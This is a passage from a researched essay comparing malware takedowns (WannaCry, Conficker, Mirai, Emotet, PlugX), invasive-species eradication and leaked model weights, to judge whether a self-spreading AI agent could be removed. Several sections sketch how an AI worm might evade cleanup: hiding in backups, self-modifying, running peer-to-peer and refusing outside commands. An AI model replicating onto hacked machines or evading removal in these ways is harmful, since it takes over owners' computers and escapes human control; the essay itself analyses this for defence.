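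The kill switch also worked only while the worm could get a response from the web address it checked. Hutchins spent part of the afternoon keeping his servers from overloading. Administrators had to leave the address unblocked, even though blocking an address connected with malware is an obvious precaution. If a network blocked it, the check would fail and the worm would run. DShield, a service that tracks attacks, told administrators to make sure their computers could reach the address.

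### What the kill switch left behind

Registering the address did not recover files that WannaCry had already encrypted, and UNIAN reported that it came too late to help Europe and Asia. Infosecurity Magazine's *NHS and Government to Blame for WannaCry, Says NAO* reports that England's health service recorded 6,912 cancelled appointments and operations and estimated the true number at about 19,000. It adds that the auditors thought the damage could have been far worse if the address had not been registered.

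Registering the domain did not repair the flaw in Windows. Hutchins warned that he had stopped only one version, and that the attackers could remove the domain check and try again. Microsoft, unusually, issued a patch for versions of Windows it no longer supported, but owners still had to install it.

Altered versions appeared within days. On 15 May, researchers at the security company Check Point found one that checked a different address and registered that address, according to Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017). The new address was soon receiving one connection per second. Whoever changed the address had evidently left the rest of the check in place, so registering the new one stopped this version too.

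Other versions bypassed the kill switch. By 2019 Sophos had found 12,480 variants, and about 2,700 samples with the bypass accounted for 98% of its detections, SiliconANGLE (2019) reported. In August 2019 alone, Sophos blocked more than 4.3 million attempts to infect its customers' computers. One infected machine can make many attempts, however, and Mackenzie puts the number of computers affected only in the thousands.

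Most of these copies did far less harm than the original. Sophos found that nearly all of them could still spread but could no longer encrypt files, because their code was damaged. WannaCry skips machines that already have a copy, so a broken copy also protects a computer from a working one. SecurityBrief New Zealand's *From predator to high-risk vaccine* (2019) takes its title from this effect. But as ITWeb pointed out, any computer with a broken copy probably still lacks the patch, so other malware can get in by the same route.

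### Sending one worm after another

If a harmless copy can keep out a harmful one, defenders might build a worm that removes another worm. The idea dates back to the Arpanet, the internet's forerunner. In 1971 Bob Thomas, an engineer at the company BBN, wrote Creeper, an experimental program that moved between computers on the network and displayed a message daring people to catch it. His colleague Ray Tomlinson made a version that copied itself, then wrote a second program, Reaper, to travel the network and delete Creeper.

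Conditions were very favourable for Reaper, which is usually remembered as a success. The network was small, Creeper was not designed to do harm, and Tomlinson knew exactly what to look for because he had written the self-copying version of Creeper.

The worm Blaster began spreading through a Windows flaw on 11 August 2003, about four weeks after Microsoft released a patch. A week later, an unknown author released a second worm, Welchia, also called Nachi. It entered computers through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, tried to install Microsoft's patch and restarted the machine. Its author had also set it to remove itself in 2004. In theory, Welchia was almost an ideal counter-worm, because it both removed the infection and fixed the flaw.

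In practice, Welchia caused serious disruption. It looked for new machines by sending out so many test messages that it swamped the networks it was meant to help. It disrupted Air Canada's check-in and the US Navy and Marine Corps intranet, and in September it interrupted the State Department's system for checking visa applicants. It also used a second flaw, so it could infect machines that Blaster could not. Nobody had asked the owners whether their computers could safely restart or whether the patch would interfere with other software.

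Some of these faults were avoidable. A more careful author could have made Welchia search more slowly, though it would then have reached fewer machines before Blaster did. Other problems are inherent in any counter-worm. It has to break into computers without permission, its author cannot test it on every kind of machine it will reach, and if it goes wrong, defenders have two worms to remove. Proposals to send defensive AI after a rogue AI face the same difficulties.

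### Which of these weaknesses an attacker can remove

Attackers can easily remove an accidental off switch once they know about it, as they did in later versions of WannaCry, so it would be unwise to count on finding another. But removing an off switch can also make a worm easier to notice. Morris foresaw that a faked "yes" would work as an off switch, and the one-in-seven rule he added to prevent this made his worm so conspicuous.

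Attackers would find it harder to avoid relying on a fixed set of weaknesses, which Papernot gave as the reason patches could stop older worms. Each of these two worms carried the same methods of attack in every copy, so anyone who captured a copy could work out what to repair. The MIT team finished reconstructing the Morris worm's program about 36 hours after the worm's release. An attacker could give a conventional worm more methods of attack, but somebody had to find each one and write the code for it beforehand, and a captured copy would still contain them all.

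A captured copy of an AI worm like Papernot's might not contain a list of the flaws it can exploit, so defenders could fix every flaw they had seen it use and still not know whether it could exploit others.

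## How botnets were taken down, and which came back

The Morris worm and WannaCry spread without further orders from their creators, but a botnet is of little use to criminals unless they can send it orders. Defenders therefore try to cut off or take over the connection that carries those orders. This usually stops the operators from using the botnet, at least for a while, but it cleans the infected machines only if they accept a removal command from the defenders. Police and researchers removed Emotet and PlugX from infected machines this way, although criminals rebuilt Emotet within a year. They could not do the same with Conficker, which was still on nearly a million machines six years later.

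### How a sinkhole works

Against a botnet, a sinkhole like Hutchins's works as follows:

1. The malware on an infected computer contains a web address where it looks for instructions, or a formula that produces such addresses.
2. Defenders examine a captured copy and take control of the address. They can register it if nobody owns it, or get a court or the company that manages it to hand it over.
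3. They make the address lead to a server of their own.
4. Infected computers connect to that server, which records the time and each computer's IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) but sends no orders.
5. Defenders sort the records by country and network and pass them to internet providers and national security teams, who can warn the owners.

Shadowserver, an organisation that runs sinkholes, says it helps the authorities notify millions of victims a day.

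A sinkhole leaves the malware on infected computers, which keep trying to contact the same address, so defenders must control that address for as long as infected machines remain. In late 2008 the security company FireEye registered the addresses that the Srizbi spam botnet would try to contact. It could afford to do this for only about two weeks, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security. Srizbi's operators then regained control.

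Infected computers are also hard to count at a sinkhole. A home computer may get a new IP address every day and be recorded many times, while a whole office may share one address. Sinkholes for the Conficker worm recorded 223 million IP addresses in 2009, although the worm was on perhaps a twentieth as many computers.

### Conficker: cutting control without cleaning

On 23 October 2008, Microsoft patched the Windows flaw that Conficker used, four weeks before the worm appeared. One security firm estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009. A year after the worm's release, its first two versions, A and B, were on between 5 million and 13 million computers.

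Each machine infected with Conficker generated a list of 250 domain names a day and checked them for new instructions. The worm's author needed to register only one of them, but defenders had to block all 250 every day. Researchers soon worked out the formula and could generate the lists in advance. At first a small company called Support Intelligence registered 500 domain names a day, largely at its own expense. Piscitello (2010), in *Conficker Summary and Review*, calls this arrangement unsustainable. He worked for ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain name system.

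In early February 2009, Microsoft, ICANN, security researchers and the registries that manage endings such as .com and .org formed the Conficker Working Group. ICANN waived its registration fees. By 12 February, when the group announced itself about 12 weeks after the worm appeared, it had registered every domain name on the worm's lists for the next ten days.

The group had no general court order, so it relied on goodwill and on the registries' power over their own domain names. China's registry agreed quickly, but some national registries would not block names without a court order. Piscitello points out that even one day's delay can spoil the response when the list of names changes daily.

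The blocking also had to be almost perfect. On 10 and 17 March the group missed domain names it should have registered, and more machines picked up a new version, C. Nearly a million computers eventually switched to it. Version C chose from 50,000 domain names a day, spread across the country endings of more than 100 countries, and the group had less than three weeks to get those countries to help.

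If the group missed one name in 10,000, then with 250 names a day it would catch every name on 97.5% of days, but would get through a whole month without a miss less than half the time. With 50,000 names a day, it would miss five a day on average and catch them all on less than 1% of days. The longer list also had a drawback for the author. Each machine tried only 500 of the 50,000 names, so the author could reach only about 1% of the machines that day through a single missed name.

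On 1 April, the first day that version C used its new list, the group blocked every name on it. A week later, the author still updated machines infected with version C, because they could pass code directly to one another without using a web address. The update gave them a program that sold fake antivirus software. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that nearly a million people bought the software, at $50 to $100 each. In 2011, police in several countries arrested people connected with the fraud.

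Members of the working group thought their biggest success was keeping the author from controlling the botnet. This is fair for versions A and B, which were on most of the infected machines, but not for C. At least one member called the effort to clean the machines an "absolute failure". The group could not send a removal command from the sinkhole, because Conficker accepted only code with a valid digital signature, and presumably only its author had the secret key needed to produce one.

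Owners therefore had to clean their computers themselves, and Conficker made this difficult by turning off Windows updates and blocking security companies' websites. One member of the group used the blocking as a test by making a web page of images that an infected computer would fail to load, so people could see at a glance whether they had the worm.

The cleanup of Conficker was slow. Asghari and colleagues analysed sinkhole records for 62 countries up to September 2014, when nearly a million machines were still infected. If the number fell from five million to one million in about five years, it halved about every two years. Several countries had set up national centres to help internet providers warn and assist customers, but the researchers found that these had no visible effect on Conficker. Timing may partly explain this. Staff at the German centre, which opened in 2010, told the researchers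 that much of the country's response had come earlier.

The sinkhole's success may have slowed the cleanup. Asghari and colleagues suggest that some internet providers saw a botnet without a controller as too small a threat to bother their customers about. But machines that still had Conficker were often open to other attacks, and the researchers found that some also had GameoverZeus, another botnet's malware. DomainTools counted more than 700,000 infected IP addresses nearly seven years after the worm appeared, and CyberScoop reported that the security company Trend Micro counted over a million infections in 2017. The two counts used different methods, so the higher count is not evidence that Conficker had started growing again.

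### Mirai: a restart that does not last

Mirai spread in 2016 through home routers, internet-connected cameras and similar devices, many of which still had their factory passwords. It infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and peaked at about 600,000 infections, according to *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis et al., 2017). eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet* dates the peak to the end of November 2016 and reports about 100,000 infections three months later.

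Like the Morris worm, Mirai ran only in memory, so restarting a device removed it. But other infected devices were constantly searching the internet for more devices to infect, and a restarted device with the same password could be reinfected within minutes. To prevent this, the owner had to disconnect the device, restart it and change the password before reconnecting it. Few owners knew that their camera had a password or that it was attacking other people's websites.

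No single takedown could have ended Mirai, because its creators published the source code at the end of September 2016 and other criminals then ran their own botnets, each with separate control servers. Three men pleaded guilty in the United States in December 2017 to creating the original, but by then anyone could build a new version.

Internet providers could reach the owners. Engadget reports that some providers notified customers of infections and then limited their connections to a short list of safe websites, "to great effect". It gives no figures, and the fall from the peak may have had other causes, such as owners replacing devices. Still, the method suits this kind of malware because a provider can block new attacks while the customer fixes the device. A later British law addressed the cause by banning easily guessed default passwords on such products.

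US authorities dealt with reinfection more directly in early 2024, when they cleaned routers infected with Moobot, a descendant of Mirai. Russian military intelligence was using the routers to spy. With a court's permission, investigators used Moobot to delete the stolen and malicious files, according to the Justice Department. They then changed each router's firewall settings, which owners could change back, to block access from outside so the hackers could not return before the owner had secured the device.

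### Emotet: an uninstaller sent by the police

Emotet spread by email and let its operators install other malware, including QBot and Trickbot. FBI agents identified about 1.6 million computers that it had infected between April 2020 and mid-January 2021, according to ASIS International's *Global Law Enforcement Effort Takes Down EMOTET*. By the time the police operation became public, Britain's National Crime Agency and its partners had spent nearly two years mapping Emotet's servers, according to ITPro's *Europol takes down 'dangerous' Emotet botnet*.

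Police took down the Emotet botnet in the last week of January 2021. They gained control of several hundred servers from the inside and arrested two people in Ukraine. Eurojust announced the result on 27 January in *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021).

Police also replaced the copy of Emotet on some of these servers with a file of their own. Infected computers downloaded it as an ordinary update and from then on connected only to servers run by Germany's federal police, the BKA. The file also contained an uninstaller set to run on 25 April, which gave the BKA three months to collect evidence from the connections. The BKA said it had redirected more than 50,000 systems, according to TechTarget's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*. This figure is far below 1.6 million, probably because the larger one covers every infection found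 over more than nine months, including those on machines that owners had already cleaned.

On 25 April the uninstaller deleted the entries that made Windows start Emotet, then closed the program. It could not reach a computer that had been offline since January, although Vumetric's *Emotet malware forcibly removed today by German police update* (2021) described the operation as a removal from all infected devices. The uninstaller also did not remove QBot, Trickbot or anything else that criminals had installed through Emotet.

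Emotet returned in November 2021, less than ten months after the takedown. Criminals used Trickbot, which Emotet had once helped to spread, to install a new version on computers that Trickbot had infected. The new botnet had its own control servers and sent spam in bursts, with long pauses, into 2023. This was a new outbreak rather than a revival of the old copies, so the uninstaller had not failed. But cleaning every machine would not have eradicated Emotet, because people who still had the program and a way to reach victims could start again.

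Police have since targeted several kinds of malware at once, to make it harder to use one botnet to rebuild another. In May 2025 an international campaign called Operation Endgame seized 300 servers and 650 domains and issued 20 arrest warrants, according to Daily Security Review's *Latrodectus Malware Infected Over 44,000 IPs Before Operation Endgame Takedown*. Its targets included Trickbot and QakBot (also called QBot), which the FBI had already taken down in 2023 with its own uninstaller. Many computers infected with Latrodectus, another target, may still have been running it after the operation.

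In November 2025 the same campaign disrupted Rhadamanthys, a program that steals passwords and other data. Shadowserver's *News & Insights* reported that police obtained copies of the criminals' databases, which recorded more than 525,000 infections in 226 countries and territories since March. Shadowserver shared parts of the data so that administrators could look for infected machines and any other malware on them. Defenders had an unusually good list of victims, but they still had to clean the machines themselves.

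### PlugX: a removal command already in the malware

PlugX is spying malware that the US government links to Chinese state-sponsored hackers. One version copies itself to USB drives and infects the Windows computers they are later plugged into. This version kept spreading after its operators had apparently abandoned it. In September 2023 the French security company Sekoia took over the address that infected computers still contacted for instructions.

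SecurityWeek reported that by April 2024 just over 100,000 IP addresses were contacting Sekoia's sinkhole. Security Affairs' *French authorities launch disinfection operation to eradicate PlugX malware from infected hosts* gives a total of almost 2.5 million infections in more than 170 countries. This version of PlugX did not give its victims individual identifiers, so neither figure is a count of machines.

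The defenders against Conficker held the right addresses but could not produce its author's signature, whereas PlugX did not check for a signature. Aimé and Meslay, two researchers who worked at Sekoia, explain in *Unplugging PlugX* (2024) that its weak encryption made it easy for whoever held the address to communicate with the infected computers. They also found that the malware had a built-in command to delete itself. According to Courthouse News, the command made PlugX delete the files it had created, stop running and remove itself, without touching the owner's files.

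The researchers also considered a more thorough method, a program that would clean both the computer and any USB drives connected to it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* says that the campaign mainly used the self-delete command because it was simpler and less intrusive. This was a sensible way to limit damage, but it left the worm on USB drives, which could reinfect a cleaned computer. No command could reach infected computers that were offline.

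### Running code on strangers' computers

Sekoia could have deleted PlugX from computers around the world but left the decision to governments. Sending commands to somebody's computer without permission is illegal in many countries, even to help. Morris was convicted under a law against unauthorised access. Like Welchia, a removal command also runs without the owner's consent and might damage a machine it hasn't been tested on, such as hospital equipment.

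Sekoia's solution was "sovereign disinfection", in which each country's authorities could receive the sinkhole's records for their own territory and decide whether to have the malware deleted there. Thirty-four countries asked for the records, and 22 showed interest in going further. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese PlugX Malware Deleted in Global Law Enforcement Operation* reports that operations had taken place in ten countries by late December 2024, with 59,475 deletion messages sent to 5,539 IP addresses. PlugX had appeared in about 170 countries, so ten is a small share, even allowing for countries with few infections. Each address received about 11 messages on average, perhaps because several infected computers shared an address or because some caught the worm again.

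In the United States, a judge's permission replaced the owners' consent. Since December 2016, federal court rules have let one judge authorise remote searches of hacked computers in many parts of the country at once. According to the Justice Department's January 2025 account, the FBI first tested the PlugX commands with its French partners and confirmed that the commands did not interfere with a computer's normal functions or collect the contents of its files. A federal court in Pennsylvania then issued nine warrants, starting in August 2024. The last expired on 3 January 2025. Nine were probably needed because a rule gives officers at most 14 days to carry out each one.

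These safeguards deal with damage better than with owners' consent. The FBI told owners through their internet providers only after the deletion, and The Record reports that officials were able to delay public disclosure until January. But asking first would have been slow, and the FBI could not easily have identified the person behind each IP address.

The operation removed PlugX from about 4,258 US computers and networks. At least 45,000 US addresses had contacted the control server since September 2023, according to Schneier on Security's *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers* (2025). Because one computer can use many addresses, the number of infections that survived can't be calculated from these figures, but many may have.

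The legal position was less clear for Emotet. According to a US affidavit quoted by Makologics, foreign police replaced the malware on servers "physically located in their jurisdiction". Infected computers in other countries then downloaded the police file from those servers, so the authority to change a server in one country led to software running on private computers in many others. The security company Malwarebytes raised the "thorniness" of police distributing code in this way, even though this uninstaller was very simple.

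### What a peer-to-peer botnet leaves to defenders

Two features made remote cleanup possible. Defenders could take over a central channel, and the infected machines would accept a removal command through it.

| Botnet | Central channel | Removal through that channel | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker A and B | Daily lists of web addresses | Impossible without the author's signature | Nearly a million machines after six years |
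| Mirai | Separate servers for each operator | No common command for all the botnets | About 100,000 devices after the peak, and many variants |
| Emotet | Several hundred servers | Yes, through a police update | Other malware, and people able to rebuild it |
| PlugX | One abandoned address | Yes, through a built-in command | USB drives, offline computers and countries that did not act |

An attacker can remove both features. Conficker's author signed the worm's updates from the start, and within months version C could also pass them directly between machines. Police might still obtain the signing key by arresting the author or seizing the computer that holds it, but investigators had not publicly identified an author when the Conficker working group's history came out.

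Defenders can sometimes disrupt the links between machines in a peer-to-peer botnet, but the operators may repair them. Asghari and colleagues describe the attempt to sinkhole GameoverZeus, a peer-to-peer botnet, as a tug of war rather than a definitive takedown. When disrupting the links doesn't work, defenders have to work on the machines themselves, by patching flaws, changing passwords and getting internet providers to isolate infected customers. They would have to do the same against the AI successor to Mirai that Anthropic has proposed as a threat, if its copies carried their own models and accepted no outside commands.

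Conficker C, a peer-to-peer botnet, shrank from more than a million IP addresses in April 2009 to between 300,000 and 400,000 in early December, while versions A and B stayed roughly level. The Rendon Group lists several ways for version C to update itself but none for infecting a clean computer. If that is right, new infections were not replacing the machines that owners cleaned, so even slow cleaning was enough to shrink the botnet. Defenders who cannot command a botnet can therefore still shrink it if they stop it from spreading.

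## When invasive species can be eradicated

Defenders who cannot send commands to a botnet have to remove it from each machine, much as rangers have to remove every rat from an island. Perrigo and others compare escaped AI agents to invasive species, and biologists have well over a century of records showing which invaders people managed to remove. Most successes were on small islands or against small infestations. The best-known success on a continent was against a parasitic fly called the screwworm, which has returned to some of the cleared areas since 2023.

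### The conditions for eradication

Bomford and O'Brien, in *Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests*, a feasibility study from the mid-1990s, define eradication as getting rid of every wild population in a given area for good, through a campaign that must finish by a set date. They drew their conditions from campaigns against goats in New Zealand and coypus (large South American rodents) in England, and from attempts to eradicate human diseases. Three are essential:

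- people remove animals faster than the animals reproduce, at every population density;
- no animals arrive from outside;
- every animal that can breed is at risk.

Three more conditions determine whether eradication is a better choice than permanent control. People must be able to detect animals at low densities, the benefits must justify the cost, and the law and public opinion must allow the campaign. In *Turning the Tide*, Veitch and Clout (2002) call the conditions "well-accepted" and add good planning and a commitment to finish.

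The first condition is that *d* must still exceed *b* when few animals are left and each is hard to find. Hunters took 12 years to clear goats from New Zealand's Raoul Island, which covers less than 3,000 hectares. The survivors of each cull learned to avoid hunters and dogs. They also had more to eat, and their birth rate doubled. Finding the last goat took 1,000 hunter-days.

The third condition is not met if some animals inherit wariness of traps or resistance to poison. Using several methods helps. On Kapiti Island, also in New Zealand, trapping alone could not remove the last possums, so the campaign added poison and trained dogs.

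Managers need to know whether any animals are left before they can safely end a campaign. Landcare Research's *Start and stop rules in pest eradication* points out that finding no survivors does not prove there are none. Searching everywhere is expensive, so managers usually wait for survivors to multiply until they become obvious, then repeat the operation. It is easy to declare success too early, and Bomford and O'Brien mention that California had "eradicated" the oriental fruit fly 15 times.

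### Success rates on islands and in Californian fields

*The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication* (Spatz, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) covers all reported attempts to remove introduced vertebrates from islands between 1872 and 2019. It lists 1,550 attempts on 998 islands, 97% of them against mammals, and reports a success rate of 88%, which excludes 167 cases in which the animals later reinvaded. Anyone trying to recall software would count those cases as failures, which lowers the rate to 78%.

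| Target | Successes | Failures | Reinvasions | Success rate | Rate if reinvasions count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rats | 545 | 74 | 135 | 88% | 72% |
| Mice | 51 | 19 | 7 | 73% | 66% |
| Cats | 80 | 12 | 5 | 87% | 82% |
| Goats and other hoofed animals, except pigs | 150 | 13 | 4 | 92% | 90% |
| All vertebrates | 1,081 | 146 | 167 | 88% | 78% |

The true rates are probably lower, because people report failures less often than successes. Most of the islands were also tiny, and half of the successful rat eradications were on islands of about 10 hectares or less. But methods have improved a great deal. Veitch and Clout reported in 2002 that New Zealand teams were clearing Norway rats from islands of up to 11,000 hectares, over a thousand times the size of the first islands they cleared about 40 years earlier.

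A study of Californian weeds by Rejmánek and Pitcairn, published in 2002, related success to the area infested. It covered 18 species and 53 separate infestations over 28 years, according to *Progress toward environmental weed eradication in New Zealand*. EPPO's *Evaluating the feasibility of eradication for terrestrial weed incursions* (2007), from the plant protection organisation for Europe and the Mediterranean, summarises the results:

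- below 1 hectare, eradication was almost always possible;
- between 1 and 100 hectares, about 30% of infestations were eradicated;
- between 100 and 1,000 hectares, about 25% were.

Rejmánek and Pitcairn thought eradication was unlikely to succeed above 1,000 hectares because costs rose so steeply with size. The study covered only 53 infestations, so the difference between the 30% and 25% success rates could easily be chance. The drop in success above one hectare is too large to dismiss as chance, but the larger infestations may also have differed in species or terrain, which could explain part of it.

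### The screwworm's defeat and return

The screwworm is the larva of a fly that lays its eggs in the wounds of warm-blooded animals, where the maggots eat living flesh. The Congressional Research Service's *New World Screwworm* (2026) describes how the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) fought it. Factories breed the flies, sterilise them with gamma radiation and send them out for release, mostly from aircraft. A female generally mates only once, so if she mates with a sterile male, none of her eggs hatch.

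Unlike hunting, this method works better as the target becomes scarcer. Suppose an area has a million wild flies of each sex, and each female that mates with a fertile male leaves five daughters and five sons. Each generation, aircraft release 9 million sterile males that compete equally with the wild ones. Only one female in ten then produces young, so the next generation has 500,000 of each sex. Sterile males now outnumber wild ones by 18 to one. The next three generations have about 132,000, 9,500 and 50 of each sex, and then the population dies out. But with only 3 million sterile males, a quarter of the females would produce young, and the population would grow by 25% in the first generation.

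The USDA declared the United States free of the screwworm in 1966, except for Texas, which followed in 1982. The campaign then moved south through Mexico and Central America. Nobody tried to clear South America, so the United States and Panama kept releasing sterile flies over the Darién Gap, the jungle between Panama and Colombia, as a permanent barrier against new arrivals.

This barrier failed in 2023. The fly spread through Panama and reached Costa Rica and Nicaragua later that year, according to CBS News' *What to know about the flesh-eating New World screwworm fly*. It was in southern Mexico by November 2024. Farm Policy News reported that Mexico had confirmed 27,449 cases by the time the fly reached Texas in June 2026.

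No authority has publicly explained the failure. The USDA has pointed to a doubling of cattle numbers in Darién since 2006, poor care of animals' wounds and problems with supplies for breeding flies. Some researchers suspect that the factory strain had become worse at competing for mates.

The United States recorded three new screwworm infestations in September 2026 and more than 90 in November, across Texas, New Mexico and Arizona, according to Marfa Public Radio's *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest* (2026). An entomologist told the station that summer heat and drought had held the fly back. Factories in Panama and Mexico were producing about 200 million sterile flies a week. The USDA has estimated that pushing the fly back to the Darién Gap would take 500 million a week, according to Sanchez's *Flesh-eating screwworm reappears in US* (2026).

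Small outbreaks are much cheaper to end than large ones. When the New World screwworm fly infested deer in the Florida Keys in 2016, the federal government eradicated it there by March 2017 for about $3.2 million. The new factory being built in Texas to breed sterile screwworm flies will cost an estimated $600 million.

Worldwide eradication makes a barrier unnecessary because no source of reinvasion remains. *Eradications of vertebrate pests in Australia* describes the global eradication of rinderpest, a viral disease of cattle and other hoofed animals, as probably the most remarkable success.

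### Cane toads, mink and the importance of distance

Officials released cane toads in Queensland in 1935 to eat beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads have since spread across northern Australia into Western Australia, and nobody has found a way to remove them from the mainland. A female can lay thousands of eggs at a time, so a few survivors can quickly replace the toads that people catch. Even on islands, Spatz and colleagues found only four attempts to eradicate frogs or toads, and one of them had lasting success.

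The cane toad is an extreme case, but when Bomford and O'Brien wrote, nobody had eradicated any well-established introduced vertebrate from a continent. They cite a comparison by the biologist Michael Usher, who concluded that how far animals travel matters more to eradication than how fast they breed. Campaigns in Britain eradicated muskrats and coypus, which breed quickly but don't travel far. A campaign against mink, which breed more slowly, failed because they spread over much longer distances.

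### Where software is easier to remove, and where it is harder

Copies of one program are more alike than animals of one species, so a single method is more likely to work on all of them. A built-in command removed PlugX from infected computers in several countries without anyone having to visit them. But this advantage depends on having a way to send commands that the copies will execute. Without one, as with Conficker, the last infected machines are as hard to deal with as the last goats on Raoul Island.

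Software also multiplies much faster. Feral pigs recover quickly from culling, at 86% a year, so their numbers double in about 13 months. The agent tested by Air and colleagues needed less than an hour per machine. A month's delay for court orders matters little in a campaign against pigs, but a program that doubled daily would have a billion copies in that time if it could find enough machines. In practice, it would already have reached almost every machine it could infect.

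Distance protects computers much less than it protects islands. A worm can reach a machine on another continent as easily as one next door, so every worm is like Usher's mink in this respect. Defenders can create the equivalent of islands by disconnecting networks. Bomford and O'Brien suggest fencing a large area into sections and clearing them one at a time, and the Bellcore administrator described much the same approach to the Morris worm.

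For software, the number of owners and countries involved is probably a better measure of an infestation's size than hectares. Nearly every infected computer belongs to somebody, so the closer comparison is with inhabited islands, where the success rate was 82%. Bomford and O'Brien also say that the law must give control teams access to private land. The PlugX campaign needed similar permission in every country, and only a small share of countries had acted by the end of 2024.

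Backups resemble seeds in the soil. EPPO considers a weed eradicated only when no living seed is left, which can extend a campaign for years. Seeds eventually die, but a saved copy of a program will work for as long as somebody can read the file and run it.

Backups also make it harder to know when eradication is complete. The USDA has traditionally declared an area free of screwworm after 12 months without a detection. That is good evidence that the fly is gone, because it lives for about a month and any survivors must breed or die out. The same period without a detection is much weaker evidence that software is gone, because an inactive copy can persist without replicating and still start up later.

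Animals can adapt to an eradication campaign, as the goats on Raoul Island did, but they can't study the hunters' plans and redesign their offspring in response. People can redesign software in response to defenders' plans, and altered versions of WannaCry appeared within days. An AI worm might make some of these changes itself.

The closest software equivalent of a sterile fly is a harmless copy of a worm that keeps out working copies, as the broken copies of WannaCry did. This works only if the worm does not reinfect machines that already have a copy. A worm's author can remove the check for an existing infection, whereas female screwworms cannot stop mating. Morris weakened the check in his worm so that harmless copies could not block it.

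### Whether coexistence is a better aim

A philosopher of science argues in an essay for Aeon that trying to eradicate successful invaders is "costly and often ineffective". The philosopher favors coexisting with many of them, because some are part of nature's adjustment to the damage people have done. Bomford and O'Brien recommend ongoing control rather than eradication for most established pests, mainly for practical reasons. Eradication requires heavy spending now for benefits that may come decades later. At a discount rate of 10% a year, preventing $100 of damage 30 years from now is worth about $6 today.

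Veitch and Clout argue that permanent control can do more harm than a short eradication campaign. In Italy, animal ethicists stopped a campaign to eradicate a small population of grey squirrels, and Veitch and Clout expect later control efforts to kill many more squirrels than that campaign would have.

The essay concedes that truly harmful species "need to be fought". Software that breaks into machines belongs in this group, because every copy uses somebody's computer without permission, whereas an introduced plant may harm nobody. Joseph, who also favours coexistence, told Harvard Magazine that he expects AI agents to take part in society destructively unless there is some exchange of rights for obligations. Such an exchange might suit an agent that rents its own server, but it makes little sense for one that runs on hacked machines, because its first obligation would have to be giving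 them up.

Coexisting with this kind of software would mean continuing to control it. Defenders would keep patching machines and blocking traffic, and accept that some copies survive. They already treat Conficker and WannaCry this way, which is reasonable as long as the surviving copies do little damage. But control may become too weak after years without a serious outbreak. In 2022, screwworm cases in Panama's barrier zone reached their highest level since 2006. The factory there raised production from 20 million to 24 million sterile flies a week, but screwworms broke through the barrier the following year.

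## Why published model weights cannot be withdrawn

Publishing a model's weights is harder to reverse than most malware outbreaks, even though weights, unlike cane toads, spread only when people copy them. People who hold copies usually want to keep them, and defenders have nothing to detect when nobody is running the file.

### The leak of LLaMA

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced a family of language models called LLaMA. It gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case, under a noncommercial licence. A week later, on 3 March, somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. CyberScoop reported that the model was soon easy to get through torrents. Torrent users download pieces of a file from one another, so there is no central server to shut down, and each new copy can become another source. The largest LLaMA model had 65 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter,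 its weights are about 130 gigabytes, which would take about 29 hours to download at 10 megabits per second.

Meta responded with takedown requests. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, shared the text of one and cautioned users against uploading the weights, according to Vice. On 20 March, in its *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), Meta asked GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to remove llama-dl, a project that helped people obtain the model. Because the sender believed that most copies of the project on GitHub also infringed Meta's rights, GitHub applied the notice to the project and all its copies, 403 in total. But the notice came 17 days after the leak and affected only GitHub, not the torrents or the files that people had already downloaded.

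After the leak, Meta released its next model, Llama 2, with fewer restrictions, though the leak may not have caused this change. In July 2023 it published the model for almost anyone to download and allowed most businesses to use it.

### A deleted page and its copies

In a later case, the publisher itself removed the model. The New York company Runway took Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, off Hugging Face in August 2024. David Thiel, a Stanford researcher, had called for withdrawing models that could still produce child abuse imagery, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. But Runway said it was retiring models that nobody actively maintained.

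After Runway deleted Stable Diffusion v1.5, other people put it back online, so the deletion made the model only slightly harder to find. Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* has a file with the same hash as Runway's original. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, so the copy is almost certainly exact. In July 2025, aki0327 asked for access to the missing page in the Hugging Face forum thread *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, and another user replied with the name of a repository that had the same content.

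### How far each method reaches

Deleting a download page takes effect immediately and needs no one else's permission. But it stops only people who don't look elsewhere and programs that fetch the weights from that one address. Those programs could include an AI worm that downloads a new copy of its model onto each machine it infects.

Changing the licence mainly affects later versions and companies that want to obey the rules. In September 2025 Microsoft removed a speech generator, VibeVoice-Large, about ten days after publishing it. A volunteer had uploaded a copy the day before, according to the mirror page *vibevoice-models*, which keeps the original MIT licence. That licence lets anyone copy and share the model, and has no clause for withdrawing permission.

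A permissive licence also weakens legal notices. Meta could object to copies of LLaMA because it had never allowed people to redistribute the model, but a developer that publishes under the MIT licence has already agreed to copying. Even where the developer has kept its rights, it may be unclear to the hosting site's staff who owns the model. When Stability AI asked Hugging Face to remove a model that Runway had published, Hugging Face marked the ownership as disputed, according to the site's discussion page *Legal issue(s)*. Stability AI's lawyers later withdrew the request.

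Hosting sites could use hashes to block exact copies of known files, but converting a model to another number format changes its file's hash. Comfy-Org, for example, offers Stable Diffusion 1.5 in a more compact number format, and that file contains practically the same model. Users can also move to another site. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced that it would remove models of real people. 404 Media found a chat group with hundreds of members that was set up to save the removed models and upload them to Hugging Face. Some members used software that moved the models in batches.

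Governments could ban the use of a model. In *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, Feng (2026) reported in July on calls to ban Chinese open-weight models in the United States. A ban would affect companies such as Airbnb, Uber and Coinbase, which have confirmed that they run some services on these models. It would have little effect on anyone running a copy privately.

### Old versions and uncounted copies

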